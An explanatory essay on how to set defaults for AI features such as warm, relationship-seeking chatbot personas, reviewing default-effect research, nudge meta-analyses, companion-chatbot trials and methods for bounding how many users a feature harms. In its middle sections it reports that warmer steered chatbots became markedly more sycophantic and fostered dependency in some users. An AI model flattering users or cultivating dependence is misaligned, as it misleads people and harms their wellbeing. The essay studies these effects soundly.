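# Choosing AI default settings when a feature helps some users and seriously harms others

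## What is being decided when an AI feature has a default?

A default is the setting a user gets without doing anything. AI products have many defaults, including whether a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, whether it will play a romantic character, and how friendly it sounds. Choosing a default is hard when a feature leaves many users somewhat better off and a few much worse off, because users who need opposite settings all start with the same one.

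A warm persona is such a feature. ChatGPT has a Warmth menu with the options More, Default and Less, and OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* shows Default selected. Users can change the setting on the web by opening the profile menu and selecting Personalization. In OpenAI's sample replies to a request for job-interview tips, the warmer version opens with "You've got this", while the cooler one starts with advice on company research and practised answers.

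A chatbot's warmth can become what Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) call "relationship-seeking" in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The term covers behaviour that builds a bond with the user: humour and displays of personality, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure, and signs of personal investment in the user. AI companions, the chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, are the obvious example. But by the same researchers' measure, the median model released in 2025 also leans towards relationship-seeking, so the standard persona of a general chatbot is not a neutral starting point. Chatbots typically come with a single persona, the friendly and helpful assistant, although *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) notes that designers could draw on a far wider range.

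### The starting setting, the friction and the check-ins

The designer of a warm persona has to decide what its default setting is, how hard that setting is to change, and what happens once people are using the persona.

Under opt-in, the persona is off until the user turns it on. Under opt-out, it is on until the user turns it off. Under active choice, there is no default, and the user must pick a tone before the first conversation. In practice, active choice rarely removes the default entirely, because some people don't answer. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied an American firm that required new employees to state within 30 days whether they wanted to join its pension plan. About 5% never returned the form, and the firm treated them as having declined, though it did not publicise this rule. A designer who requires users to answer a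 question before using a chatbot must likewise decide what happens to those who close the screen.

Friction is any effort, delay, warning or extra step that comes before a choice. It can make a feature harder to turn on or harder to turn off. A designer who worries about harm might require users to read a warning or wait a day before turning the persona on. Some companies instead make AI features harder to turn off. *Imposing AI* (2025), a study of manipulative design, describes how the note-taking application Notion adds an AI summary field to each new database, so users who don't want it must delete it each time. It also describes how the exercise tracker Strava introduced AI comments on workouts with no way to turn them off. Where applications did have an off switch, using it involved friction, and on Google Play, turning off one AI feature was not permanent.

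A check-in is a repeated message or question, after use has begun, meant to find or prevent harm, such as a monthly question about sleep and time with friends. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors, and Needs?* (2026) proposes a standing notice, an "empathy label" that would keep the chatbot's current empathy level on the screen and show whether it comes from the global default or from that session's settings. This label is not a check-in because it informs the user about the chatbot and isn't a way to find out about the user.

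These choices depend on one another. A poor starting setting does little damage if users notice it and can change it with one tap, but it is nearly permanent if the control is five menus deep. A check-in that finds a user in trouble helps only if the setting, or something else, can then change.

The standard for judging a default is welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes, not how much they use or like the product. People may use or like a product without benefiting from it. In the trials that Kirk and colleagues ran with AI companionship, people showed signs of wanting more of it without any discernible gain in psychosocial health, so a company that counted only hours of use would have recorded a success.

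### Why the average is a poor guide

The average effect of a feature is the mean difference it makes across all users. It is a reasonable summary when people respond more or less alike, but it fails when the response is bimodal, meaning that the distribution of individual effects has two peaks, here one of benefit and one of harm. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives the example of apples that keep people healthy and oranges that make them ill to the same degree. The average effect of fruit is then zero, even though both fruits affect health and the sensible advice is to eat apples and avoid oranges.

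The same AI feature can affect different people differently. For example, a hypothetical product with 1,000 users might have a warm persona that makes 900 of them better off by 2 units of welfare each and the other 100 worse off by 10 units each.

| Arrangement | The 900 who gain | The 100 who lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On for everyone | +1,800 | −1,000 | +800 |
| Off for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
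| Perfect sorting (on for the 900, off for the 100) | +1,800 | 0 | +1,800 |

With the persona on for everyone, the average effect is +0.8 units per user, but no user experiences that effect. A product team that saw only this figure would think the persona was a mild improvement and leave it on. If the 100 harmed users lost 18 units each instead of 10, the average would be exactly zero, and the team might conclude that the persona does nothing, even though it affects every user. The totals also count a unit of harm as equal to a unit of benefit, which is a contestable assumption.

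Users could in principle close the gap between +800 and +1,800 themselves. Opt-out would reach +1,800 if each of the 100 recognised the harm and switched the persona off, and opt-in would reach it if each of the 900 recognised the benefit and switched it on. The default would then hardly matter, so its importance depends on how many people keep the setting they start with.

### Why people stay where they start

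The best-known evidence on the effect of defaults comes from US workplace pensions called 401(k) plans, which Madrian and Shea studied in 2001. Drawing on that work and later studies, Carroll and colleagues report that switching from opt-in to opt-out enrollment can raise participation among new employees by more than 50 percentage points. At first, about three-quarters of those enrolled automatically also kept both the default contribution rate and the default investments. People also stick with bad defaults. Under opt-in, many employees stayed out of their plan even when joining would have brought them large and practically certain gains.

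Much of this is delay rather than refusal. At the firm with the 30-day form, initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than it was after the firm replaced the form with a telephone line that employees could ring at any time. Under the telephone system, employees took up to thirty months to reach the savings rates that the form had produced at once. Carroll and colleagues offer two explanations. Leaving a default takes effort, which is easier to spare on some days than on others, so it can be sensible to wait for a quiet day. But people also give too much weight to the present, a tendency economists call present bias, so they keep putting off the change.

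An experiment in Afghanistan supports this account. In the working-paper version, Callen, Blumenstock and Ghani report that they randomly assigned 949 employees of a large private firm to variants of a savings account. Employees who started with a contribution rate of 5% were 40 percentage points more likely to contribute than those who started at zero. An employer would have had to add 50% to employees' contributions to get the same result. The published article, *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018), attributes most of the effect to present bias and to the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans.

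Inattention is a separate cause, and the clearest evidence for it comes from software. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) offered some Google users $10 to make Bing their default search engine for two days, then left them alone. 81% accepted, and Bing's share among them was still 66% after a week and 46% after two months. When asked why they had kept Bing, 38% of those who had done so said they preferred it, but 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy to. Using a model of the data, the researchers estimate that switching takes almost no effort but that 34% of users are persistently inattentive. If that carries over to a chatbot's settings, making a setting easier to reach would do little for about a third of users, because they would never look for it. It may not carry over fully, because the participants were paid survey-takers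 at desktop computers, and a persona is present in every reply in a way that a search engine's brand is not.

A default can also work as advice. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three reasons people keep a default. Doing nothing is easy, they read the default as what the designer thinks they should do (endorsement), or they treat it as the status quo and so as something to lose (endowment). In the paper's data, defaults that worked through endorsement or endowment had larger effects. A user whose chatbot is warm from the first message could easily assume the company thinks warmth is good for them.

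A default can also change what people want, which makes choosing one harder. When Allcott and colleagues required Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% picked Bing. They paid another group to use Bing for two weeks before offering the same choice, and 33% of those who had switched stayed with Bing. In Afghanistan, the default also changed employees' attitudes to saving, and they were more likely to actively choose to save after the study ended. So it is hard to know why a user still has a warm persona switched on after three months. They may have forgotten the setting, learned that the persona suits them, or grown attached to something that harms them.

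A default can still harm the people it doesn't suit. Allcott and colleagues estimate that making Bing the default on all browsers would raise its share by 39 percentage points and cost consumers $73 each per year, because many people would keep using it despite strongly preferring Google. Carroll and colleagues concluded that a pension default does good when the same option would be best for a large majority, but that even a well-chosen default may be undesirable when people's needs differ widely.

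### How large the effect is

The evidence that defaults affect people's choices is fairly secure, but the typical size of the effect is disputed. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in with opt-out, covering 73,675 people, and found an average effect of d = 0.68, where d is the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. In yes-or-no choices, that came to about 27 percentage points. Results varied widely, with 46 comparisons showing a clear positive effect, ten showing no clear effect, and two showing a clear effect in the opposite direction.

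The dispute began over nudges in general, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and this publication bias inflates the average. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for it and got 0.04. For "structure" nudges, the group that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and the paper calls the evidence undecided. With only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23 and the odds favoured a real effect by about three to one.

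A second reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), also put the corrected average close to zero but named defaults as an exception. This support is weaker than it looks, because the source cited for the exception is the analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, which the dispute over nudges left largely untested. That analysis did include its own check for missing studies, which raised the estimate to 0.80, but Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution because the results vary so much.

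The near-zero averages also have problems. Replication Index points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive, and that the correcting models get an average near zero by assuming that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, with a large unseen half in which nudges backfire. The positive half of that curve still averages 0.26 in one model and 0.44 in the other. More data has not settled the question. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) mentions a later synthesis of earlier meta-analyses, and *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes one that covers 14 meta-analyses and about 30 million participants. It found a small positive effect, which was indistinguishable from zero after correction, and it found no reliable way to tell which nudges work. Most of the 14 meta-analyses were of low or critically low quality.

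Individual experiments are more useful to a designer than any of these averages. In Afghanistan, randomly assigned defaults changed participation by 40 points, and nearly half of the people who agreed to use a new search engine for two days were still using it two months later. It would therefore be rash to expect all 100 harmed users to turn off an opt-out persona, or all 900 others to turn on an opt-in one. No published average can show how many would keep the default, so a company that wants to know has to measure this in its own product, separately for the users who gain and the users who lose.

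## Do AI features really help some users and harm others?

In the example of the 1,000 users, a warm persona does 900 people some good and 100 people a lot of harm. This assumption combines three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that effects differ between people, which statisticians call heterogeneity of treatment effects. A stronger claim is that some people do worse with the feature than without it. The strongest is that effects are bimodal, with two peaks and few people between them.

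The weaker claims can be true when the stronger ones are false. If a persona improved every user's life, slightly for some and greatly for others, effects would differ but nobody would be worse off. If effects instead followed a bell curve with an average gain of 1 unit and a standard deviation of 1 unit, about 16% of users would do worse with the persona, but most of them would lose little. Because the curve has only one peak, these users would blend into the rest, whereas a second peak would mean a distinct group that a designer might be able to recognise.

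### Warm and cold versions of the same chatbot

The best evidence on a warm persona comes from two randomised trials of 3,534 UK adults by Kirk and colleagues. The researchers built a "steering vector" for Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They could add this pattern to the model's internal activity to make its replies more relationship-seeking, or subtract it to make them colder. They used five strengths, from −1 (most distant) through 0 (the model's normal manner) to +1 (most relationship-seeking).

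In the larger trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and were due to answer a survey about a month later. The researchers also randomly decided whether each person discussed personal and emotional topics or UK politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants could not choose their version, and in simulations, strongly steered models kept behaving the same way even when a user asked them to change. The trials therefore show what happens when people stay on a setting someone else chose, which is similar to never changing a default.

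On 100-point scales, people rated the two warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the two cold ones, but no more helpful. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth strength of +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because heavy displays of emotion put people off. The median model released in 2025 corresponds to a strength of 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to Llama's normal manner.

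The model was also more sycophantic at warmer settings, meaning it was more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, across a slightly wider range of strengths than the trials used. A warmth setting can therefore change what a chatbot tells people as well as how it sounds.

### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to have more). The two usually rise and fall together, but a person can come to want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues tested whether this happens with warm chatbots.

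In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had lost some interest in the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more.

People did not want the AI less as the month went on. The main measure of this was how much they agreed, at the end of each week, that they felt sad their conversations were over. Agreement was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points per week in all groups, and somewhat faster with warmer models. People who had used the warm versions also scored 5.8 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. But people felt less understood by the AI over the month, and this feeling declined faster with warmer models.

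The researchers also used behaviour to measure attachment. At the end of the trial, participants could either leave or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session. But on average, people who had used the warm versions were no more likely to say goodbye than those who had used the cold ones. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

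None of this made a measurable difference to health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into an emotional health score and a social health score. The warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version, but this benefit shrank over the month. Giving the chatbot a memory had no effect on either score.

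The topic of conversation mattered more. After a month, people who discussed emotional issues had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed emotional issues were no worse off, and those who discussed politics were somewhat better off. People who discussed emotional issues may therefore have missed a benefit without being directly harmed. This is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

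An average effect near zero is compatible with a persona that affects nobody and with one that seriously harms a minority. Suppose warmth lowered the emotional health of 10% of people by half a standard deviation, a substantial harm, and did nothing for the rest. The average effect would be −0.05 standard deviations, which is at the edge of the trial's interval. If the other 90% each gained 0.06 standard deviations, the average would be almost exactly zero.

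### What the four profiles measure

Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's trends in liking and wanting over the four-week trial, then grouped people by whether each trend went up or down.

| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned engagement | Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Aligned disengagement | Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Healthy satiation | Rose | Fell | 13.8% |
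| Dependency formation | Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

They expressed the effect of warmth as a number needed to harm (NNH), which is how many people must be exposed for one additional person to show the dependency profile. The NNH was 23 for warm chatbots compared with cold ones, and also 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones. It was 11 for people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional conversations, compared with people who had neither. This last comparison is the closest to real AI companionship and has the strongest statistical evidence.

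Most people who showed the profile with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one too, so the 23.0% is not the share of people whom warmth made dependent. The number needed to harm (NNH) is 1 divided by the difference in risk, so an NNH of 23 means a difference of about 4 percentage points. Combined with the reported odds ratio, this implies that about 21% of people with a cold chatbot showed the profile, compared with about 25% of those with a warm one. For the comparison with an NNH of 11, the figures are roughly 18% and 27%.

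The profile also doesn't measure loss of welfare. Its definition doesn't include sleep, friendships, work or mental health. The sorting uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose enjoyment dipped slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone who became preoccupied with the chatbot. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people are often sad when something they value ends.

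Heavy use does not measure lost welfare either. *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and sorted them into seven types. Some users described gains in social confidence, while others risked further isolation. The amount of use did not directly predict how lonely people were. In research on video games, some intensely involved players did better than lonely people who played casually.

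Still, the dependency profile is a reasonable warning sign. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships while attachment grows, but those relationships bring benefits that the chatbot did not. If people keep returning to something that doesn't benefit them, it may take time from sleep, exercise or friends, and four weeks may be too short for the damage to appear.

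### Is a companion better than the alternative?

Comparing a warm chatbot with a cold one cannot show whether people would be better off without a chatbot. Several experiments come closer to testing this, and some of their results are positive.

De Freitas and colleagues report in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the field, companions in this research also relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a chatbot built for tasks. The relief was temporary, but it also appeared in a week-long study, and it seemed to come mainly from people feeling heard. The review also describes a six-week study in which students with access to a wellness-oriented companion improved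 in emotional and general well-being relative to students without it.

Kirk and colleagues cite work by Maples and colleagues (2024) on students who used Replika, a companion app, as evidence that companions may reduce suicidal thoughts. That would be a more serious benefit than relief from a lonely evening. These students were already using the app, so it is hard to know how they would have fared without it. But if the benefit is real, it is as important as the harms critics fear, and a default that kept such people away from companions would deprive them of it.

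Other trials found no lasting benefit. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a study of 296 first-semester university students, led by Ruo-Ning Li. Every day for two weeks, each student texted another student they did not know, chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting. The researchers stress that this does not show that chatbots are harmful.

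The comparison with human texting was not entirely fair. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) notes that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and most of the students were not very lonely to begin with. The review mentioned above adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. These problems could explain why the human partner did better than Sam, but the face-to-face meeting cannot explain why Sam did no better than a one-sentence journal.

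*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how people thought the activity affected their relationships. People who used Replika reported more desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but this difference was gone by the end. The app was not especially habit-forming either. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks later, 22% had used Replika since the study ended, compared with 62% for the word games.

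Companions may mainly change how people feel during and soon after a conversation, which would help explain why some studies find benefits and others find none. De Freitas and colleagues found relief over up to a week, while Li and colleagues found better moods but no change in loneliness after two weeks. The six-week study of students is an exception, but its app was designed to improve well-being, unlike most companions.

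A feature can also help one part of a person's life and harm another. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research in which companions improved users' mental health but may have damaged their relationships with other people. Each user might experience both effects, in which case a default could not help by sorting users into those who benefit and those who are harmed.

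### Heavy users and lonely users

Most of the alarming findings are about people who use chatbots a lot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 people, who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

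By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialised slightly less. Everyone used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But the researchers did not assign how much time people spent, and someone having a bad month might both feel lonelier and talk to a chatbot more.

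The results for voice are also less clear than they look. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who used either voice did slightly better than people who used text. But the voices led people to talk for longer, so this adjustment removes part of their effect. At high levels of use, the advantages disappeared, and the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text.

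The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial. Those who dropped out may have responded differently. The paper also divides participants into ten groups by total time spent using ChatGPT. The heaviest users had significant falls in socialising and increases in dependence and problematic use.

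Surveys of people who already use companions have a similar problem, because lonely people are more likely to use them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people are lonely, and half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others use a companion. Even if the companion has no effect, 68% of its users will be lonely, compared with 19% of non-users. If it instead cures the loneliness of 50 users, the share of lonely users falls to 45%, which is still more than twice the share among non-users. Researchers relying on such a survey could easily mistake a helpful product for a harmful one.

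This makes it hard to interpret a survey of 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, found that people who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being. But those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively or shared a lot of personal information. The researchers suggest that relying on chatbots for company may lead people to turn to them instead of to other people, or that people with low well-being may be the ones who seek company from chatbots.

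The same researchers surveyed their participants again about a year later, and 439 of the original 1,182 took part (*Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). How people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct association with their later well-being, but there was a small indirect one. People who used chatbots more at the start tended to use them more a year later, and heavier use at that point was associated with less time with other people and lower well-being. The researchers see this as evidence that chatbots displace human contact. But they measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so low well-being could equally have led people to withdraw from others and turn to chatbots.

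Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), and found some evidence that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that between 26% and 30% of people in each of the four survey rounds had used chatbots socially. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated later. The second result depended on a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, greater chatbot use did not predict a later decline. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

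Following the same people over time is better than surveying them once because it shows which change came first, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. For example, worsening depression could lead someone to turn to a chatbot in spring and feel more isolated by summer, even if the chatbot had no effect.

Randomised trials avoid this problem, but they mostly assign short daily conversations to paid volunteers, many of whom would never have chosen an AI companion. Such trials include few people who talk to one for hours every night, and the default may matter most for those people.

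### Do effects differ between people?

There is some experimental evidence that AI features help some users and harm others, though the effects are sometimes surprising. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, Fang and colleagues found that people who were emotionally dependent on the chatbot after a week became less dependent with the engaging voice than with text. People who began with little social contact socialised less after personal conversations than after open-ended ones. The researchers assigned the voices and topics at random, which makes these comparisons more informative than those based on time spent with the chatbot. But they tested many combinations of features and users, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

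If the finding about voices holds up, a rule that gave the most dependent users a colder voice might harm them. This is a good reason not to assume that vulnerable people always need less warmth.

Other traits were associated with worse outcomes in the same trial, though the chatbot may not have caused them. People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier at the end, and those who had used companion apps before were more dependent. The trial had no group that used no chatbot, so we can't tell whether these people would have become lonelier anyway.

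Two studies tested whether some users are particularly vulnerable and found no evidence that they are. Guingrich and Graziano divided their Replika users into 31 people with more signs of psychological vulnerability, such as loneliness and low self-esteem, and 47 with fewer. The more vulnerable group did not report a greater social impact, although a real difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater impact and tended to describe it as helpful.

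Zhang and colleagues found that people with few close friends and relatives were more likely to use Character.AI for companionship. But companionship use was no more strongly associated with low well-being for them than for other people, and a further test suggested that any difference was too small to matter. After the study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Stanford HAI described it in *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). That headline suggests a special danger for vulnerable people, which a survey at one point in time cannot establish.

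### Does anyone come to harm?

The main reason to think AI features help some users and harm others is a small number of very serious cases. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users, and conclude that chatbots can cause explicit harm to vulnerable people, even though their own trial found none on average. It is hard to establish what caused any single death, but trials are poorly suited to finding rare harms. If a warm persona caused a crisis in one user in 10,000, a product with 100 million users would have 10,000 cases, but the roughly 800 people in the trial who used the warm versions for four weeks would most likely include none.

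People in distress certainly use companion chatbots. Zhang and colleagues studied chats that Character.AI users had volunteered to share. Of the conversations with a high level of personal disclosure, 61% dealt with emotional distress, 18% with suicidal thoughts and 17.5% with substance use. These figures don't show how the chatbot affected users, and they can't be used to estimate how common distress is among all users, because they cover only especially personal conversations from a group of volunteers.

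Researchers at Aalto University studied Reddit posts to get better evidence of cause and effect. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users' posts were increasingly about their relationships, but also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the posts of comparison groups. In interviews, many users said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a breakup, so it is especially important that the comparison groups were going through similar difficulties. That is hard to ensure from Reddit posts.

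### Are there two peaks?

The evidence for two peaks is much weaker. Some researchers have found separate types of user, but that doesn't show that the effects on users also fall into separate groups. Liu and colleagues sorted users into seven types with a method that produces however many groups the researcher chooses, even if people vary smoothly. They chose seven partly because the groups were distinct and easy to interpret. The types also come from a single survey, which measured how lonely people were while using a chatbot. It did not measure how the chatbot had changed them, although the published version of the paper is titled *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (2025).

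Kirk and colleagues' four profiles have a similar limitation. Sorting people by whether two trends rise or fall will produce up to four groups, even if people vary continuously around one average. The researchers also found two groups with different preferences before the trials began, with 56% enthusiastic about relationship-seeking AI and 44% sceptical. But the people who want a warm chatbot are not necessarily the ones who benefit from it.

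Data from ChatGPT look more like a long tail than a second peak. Phang and colleagues automatically checked the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode for signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection. For most signs, most users showed them rarely or never. They appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few users they appeared in more than half of conversations. Over time, most users' emotional use stayed level or fell, while a small group's increased. A small group with extreme behaviour would matter to a designer whether or not it formed a peak, but how emotionally people talk to a chatbot does not show whether using it is good or bad for them.

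The idea that the same system can help some users and harm others comes most directly from *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), which is based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions. It proposes that companions intensify the emotional state a person already has, which would explain the different outcomes. If this is right, a user's emotional state when they start using a companion would be a better guide to the right setting than anything about the product. But users can't know how their lives would have gone without the companion, and 30 interviews can't show how common each outcome is.

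None of these studies measures what share of users a warm persona leaves worse off, or by how much. The 900 and the 100 in the example are therefore a possibility for designers to plan for, not an estimate.

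## How can anyone tell that users respond in opposite ways?

To know whether a warm persona has harmed someone, researchers would have to compare how that person fared with it to how they would have fared over the same months without it. Researchers can observe only one of these outcomes, a limitation statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Collecting more data does not remove it.

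A randomised trial can measure the persona's average effect. Because chance decides who gets the persona, the group without it shows how the group with it would have fared, on average, without it. The trial produces one distribution of outcomes for each group, but nothing links a person in one group to a counterpart in the other. Kirk and colleagues' four profiles do not supply this link either, because they describe how people changed on a single setting.

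*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) gives the example of a drug trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The trial would have the same results whether the drug did nothing or saved 10% of patients and killed a different 10%.

### Bounds on the fraction harmed

A trial can still put an upper limit on how many people a feature could have harmed. Suppose researchers class each user as well or unwell at the end of a trial, and 70% are well in both groups. The persona could have affected nobody, or it could have affected as many as 60% of users, helping 30% and harming 30%.

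| Kind of user | No effect | Largest possible split |
|---|---|---|
| Well either way | 70% | 40% |
| Well only with the persona | 0% | 30% |
| Well only without the persona | 0% | 30% |
| Unwell either way | 30% | 0% |

In each column, 70% are well with the persona and 70% are well without it. The fraction harmed, meaning the share of people who are well only without the persona, could therefore be anything from 0 to 30%. For any yes/no outcome, the limits are:

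max(0, P(well without) − P(well with)) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(P(well without), P(unwell with))

The lower limit holds because, if fewer people are well with the feature than without it, the feature must have harmed at least as many people as the difference. The upper limit holds because anyone the feature harms would be well without it and unwell with it, so the number harmed cannot exceed the size of either group.

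Knowing something about users beforehand can narrow the range for the fraction harmed. Suppose one question divides users into two equal halves, perhaps people who live alone and people who don't. The persona takes one half from 90% well to 50% well, and the other half from 50% to 90%. Overall, 70% are well in both trial groups. But the fraction harmed must be between 40% and 50% in the half that declines, and between 0 and 10% in the half that improves. Averaging the two halves gives a range of 20% to 30% for all users, whereas the overall result alone allowed for no harm.

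*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives bounds of this kind for any set of traits recorded before a trial. The method estimates how likely each kind of user is to do well under each setting, calculates the limits for that kind of user, and averages those limits across all users. The bounds are "sharp", meaning that the same data cannot support a narrower range. They shrink to a single number only if, for every kind of user, the outcome under at least one setting is certain. If the estimates for some kinds of user are somewhat wrong, the range usually becomes wider than necessary but still contains the truth.

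Kallus applied the method to a French trial that offered unemployed people standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private firm. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would slightly raise the overall share who found work within six months. The lower limit on the fraction harmed by this move was zero when calculated without people's traits. Adding traits raised it above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, although the traits did not predict employment especially well. The move would therefore keep some people from finding a job they would otherwise have found.

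The method cannot identify which individuals are harmed. The lower limit comes from the kinds of people whose predicted effect is negative, so it is sensible to start looking among them. The bounds apply only to people like those in the trial and to the outcome the trial measured. A yes/no outcome is crude for a feature like a warm persona because it ignores how severe each harm is. Kallus gives a version for outcomes on a scale, and related work bounds the average effect on the worst-affected tenth of people, or any other share.

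### Finding a group that loses

In the example of the two halves, the feature on average helps one identifiable group and harms the other. This split, called a qualitative interaction, is the easiest kind for a designer to act on, because the two groups need different settings.

Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published the standard test for a qualitative interaction in 1985. Researchers assume that no two groups have effects of opposite sign, then check whether the data contradict this. They divide each group's estimated effect by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty, and square the result. They add up the squares for the groups that seem to gain, do the same for the groups that seem to lose, and take the smaller sum. They reject the assumption at the usual 5% level if this sum exceeds 2.71 for two groups or 4.23 for three.

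With two groups, the effects must therefore have opposite signs, and each must be at least 1.65 standard errors from zero. Even overwhelming evidence that one group gains does not make up for weak evidence that the other loses. A trial of 400 people would be more than enough for the two halves above, because each effect is 40 percentage points and its standard error would be about 6 points.

The test's reliability depends on how people are grouped, and researchers usually group them by one trait at a time, such as age, then sex, then loneliness. According to *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, guidelines have long warned that this produces both false alarms and missed effects. Even if a persona affects everyone equally, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of showing at least one false difference. Real differences are easy to miss because each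 group is smaller than the whole trial. When a trial is split into two equal groups, the difference between their effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many people.

People also belong to many groups at once. Suppose half of users are young, half are lonely, and the two traits are unrelated. The persona lowers welfare by 3 units for users who are both young and lonely and raises it by 3 units for everyone else. The average effect is then zero among young users and among lonely users, and positive among older users and among those who aren't lonely. Analyzing age and loneliness separately would reveal no group that is worse off on average, even though the persona harms a quarter of users.

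The PATH (Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity) statement addresses this problem in medicine. Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues (2020) explain in *Using Group Data for Individual Patients* that doctors predict how a patient will do from the outcomes of similar patients, but have traditionally considered everyone in a trial similar. The statement gives guidance on two main methods for using many patient traits together.

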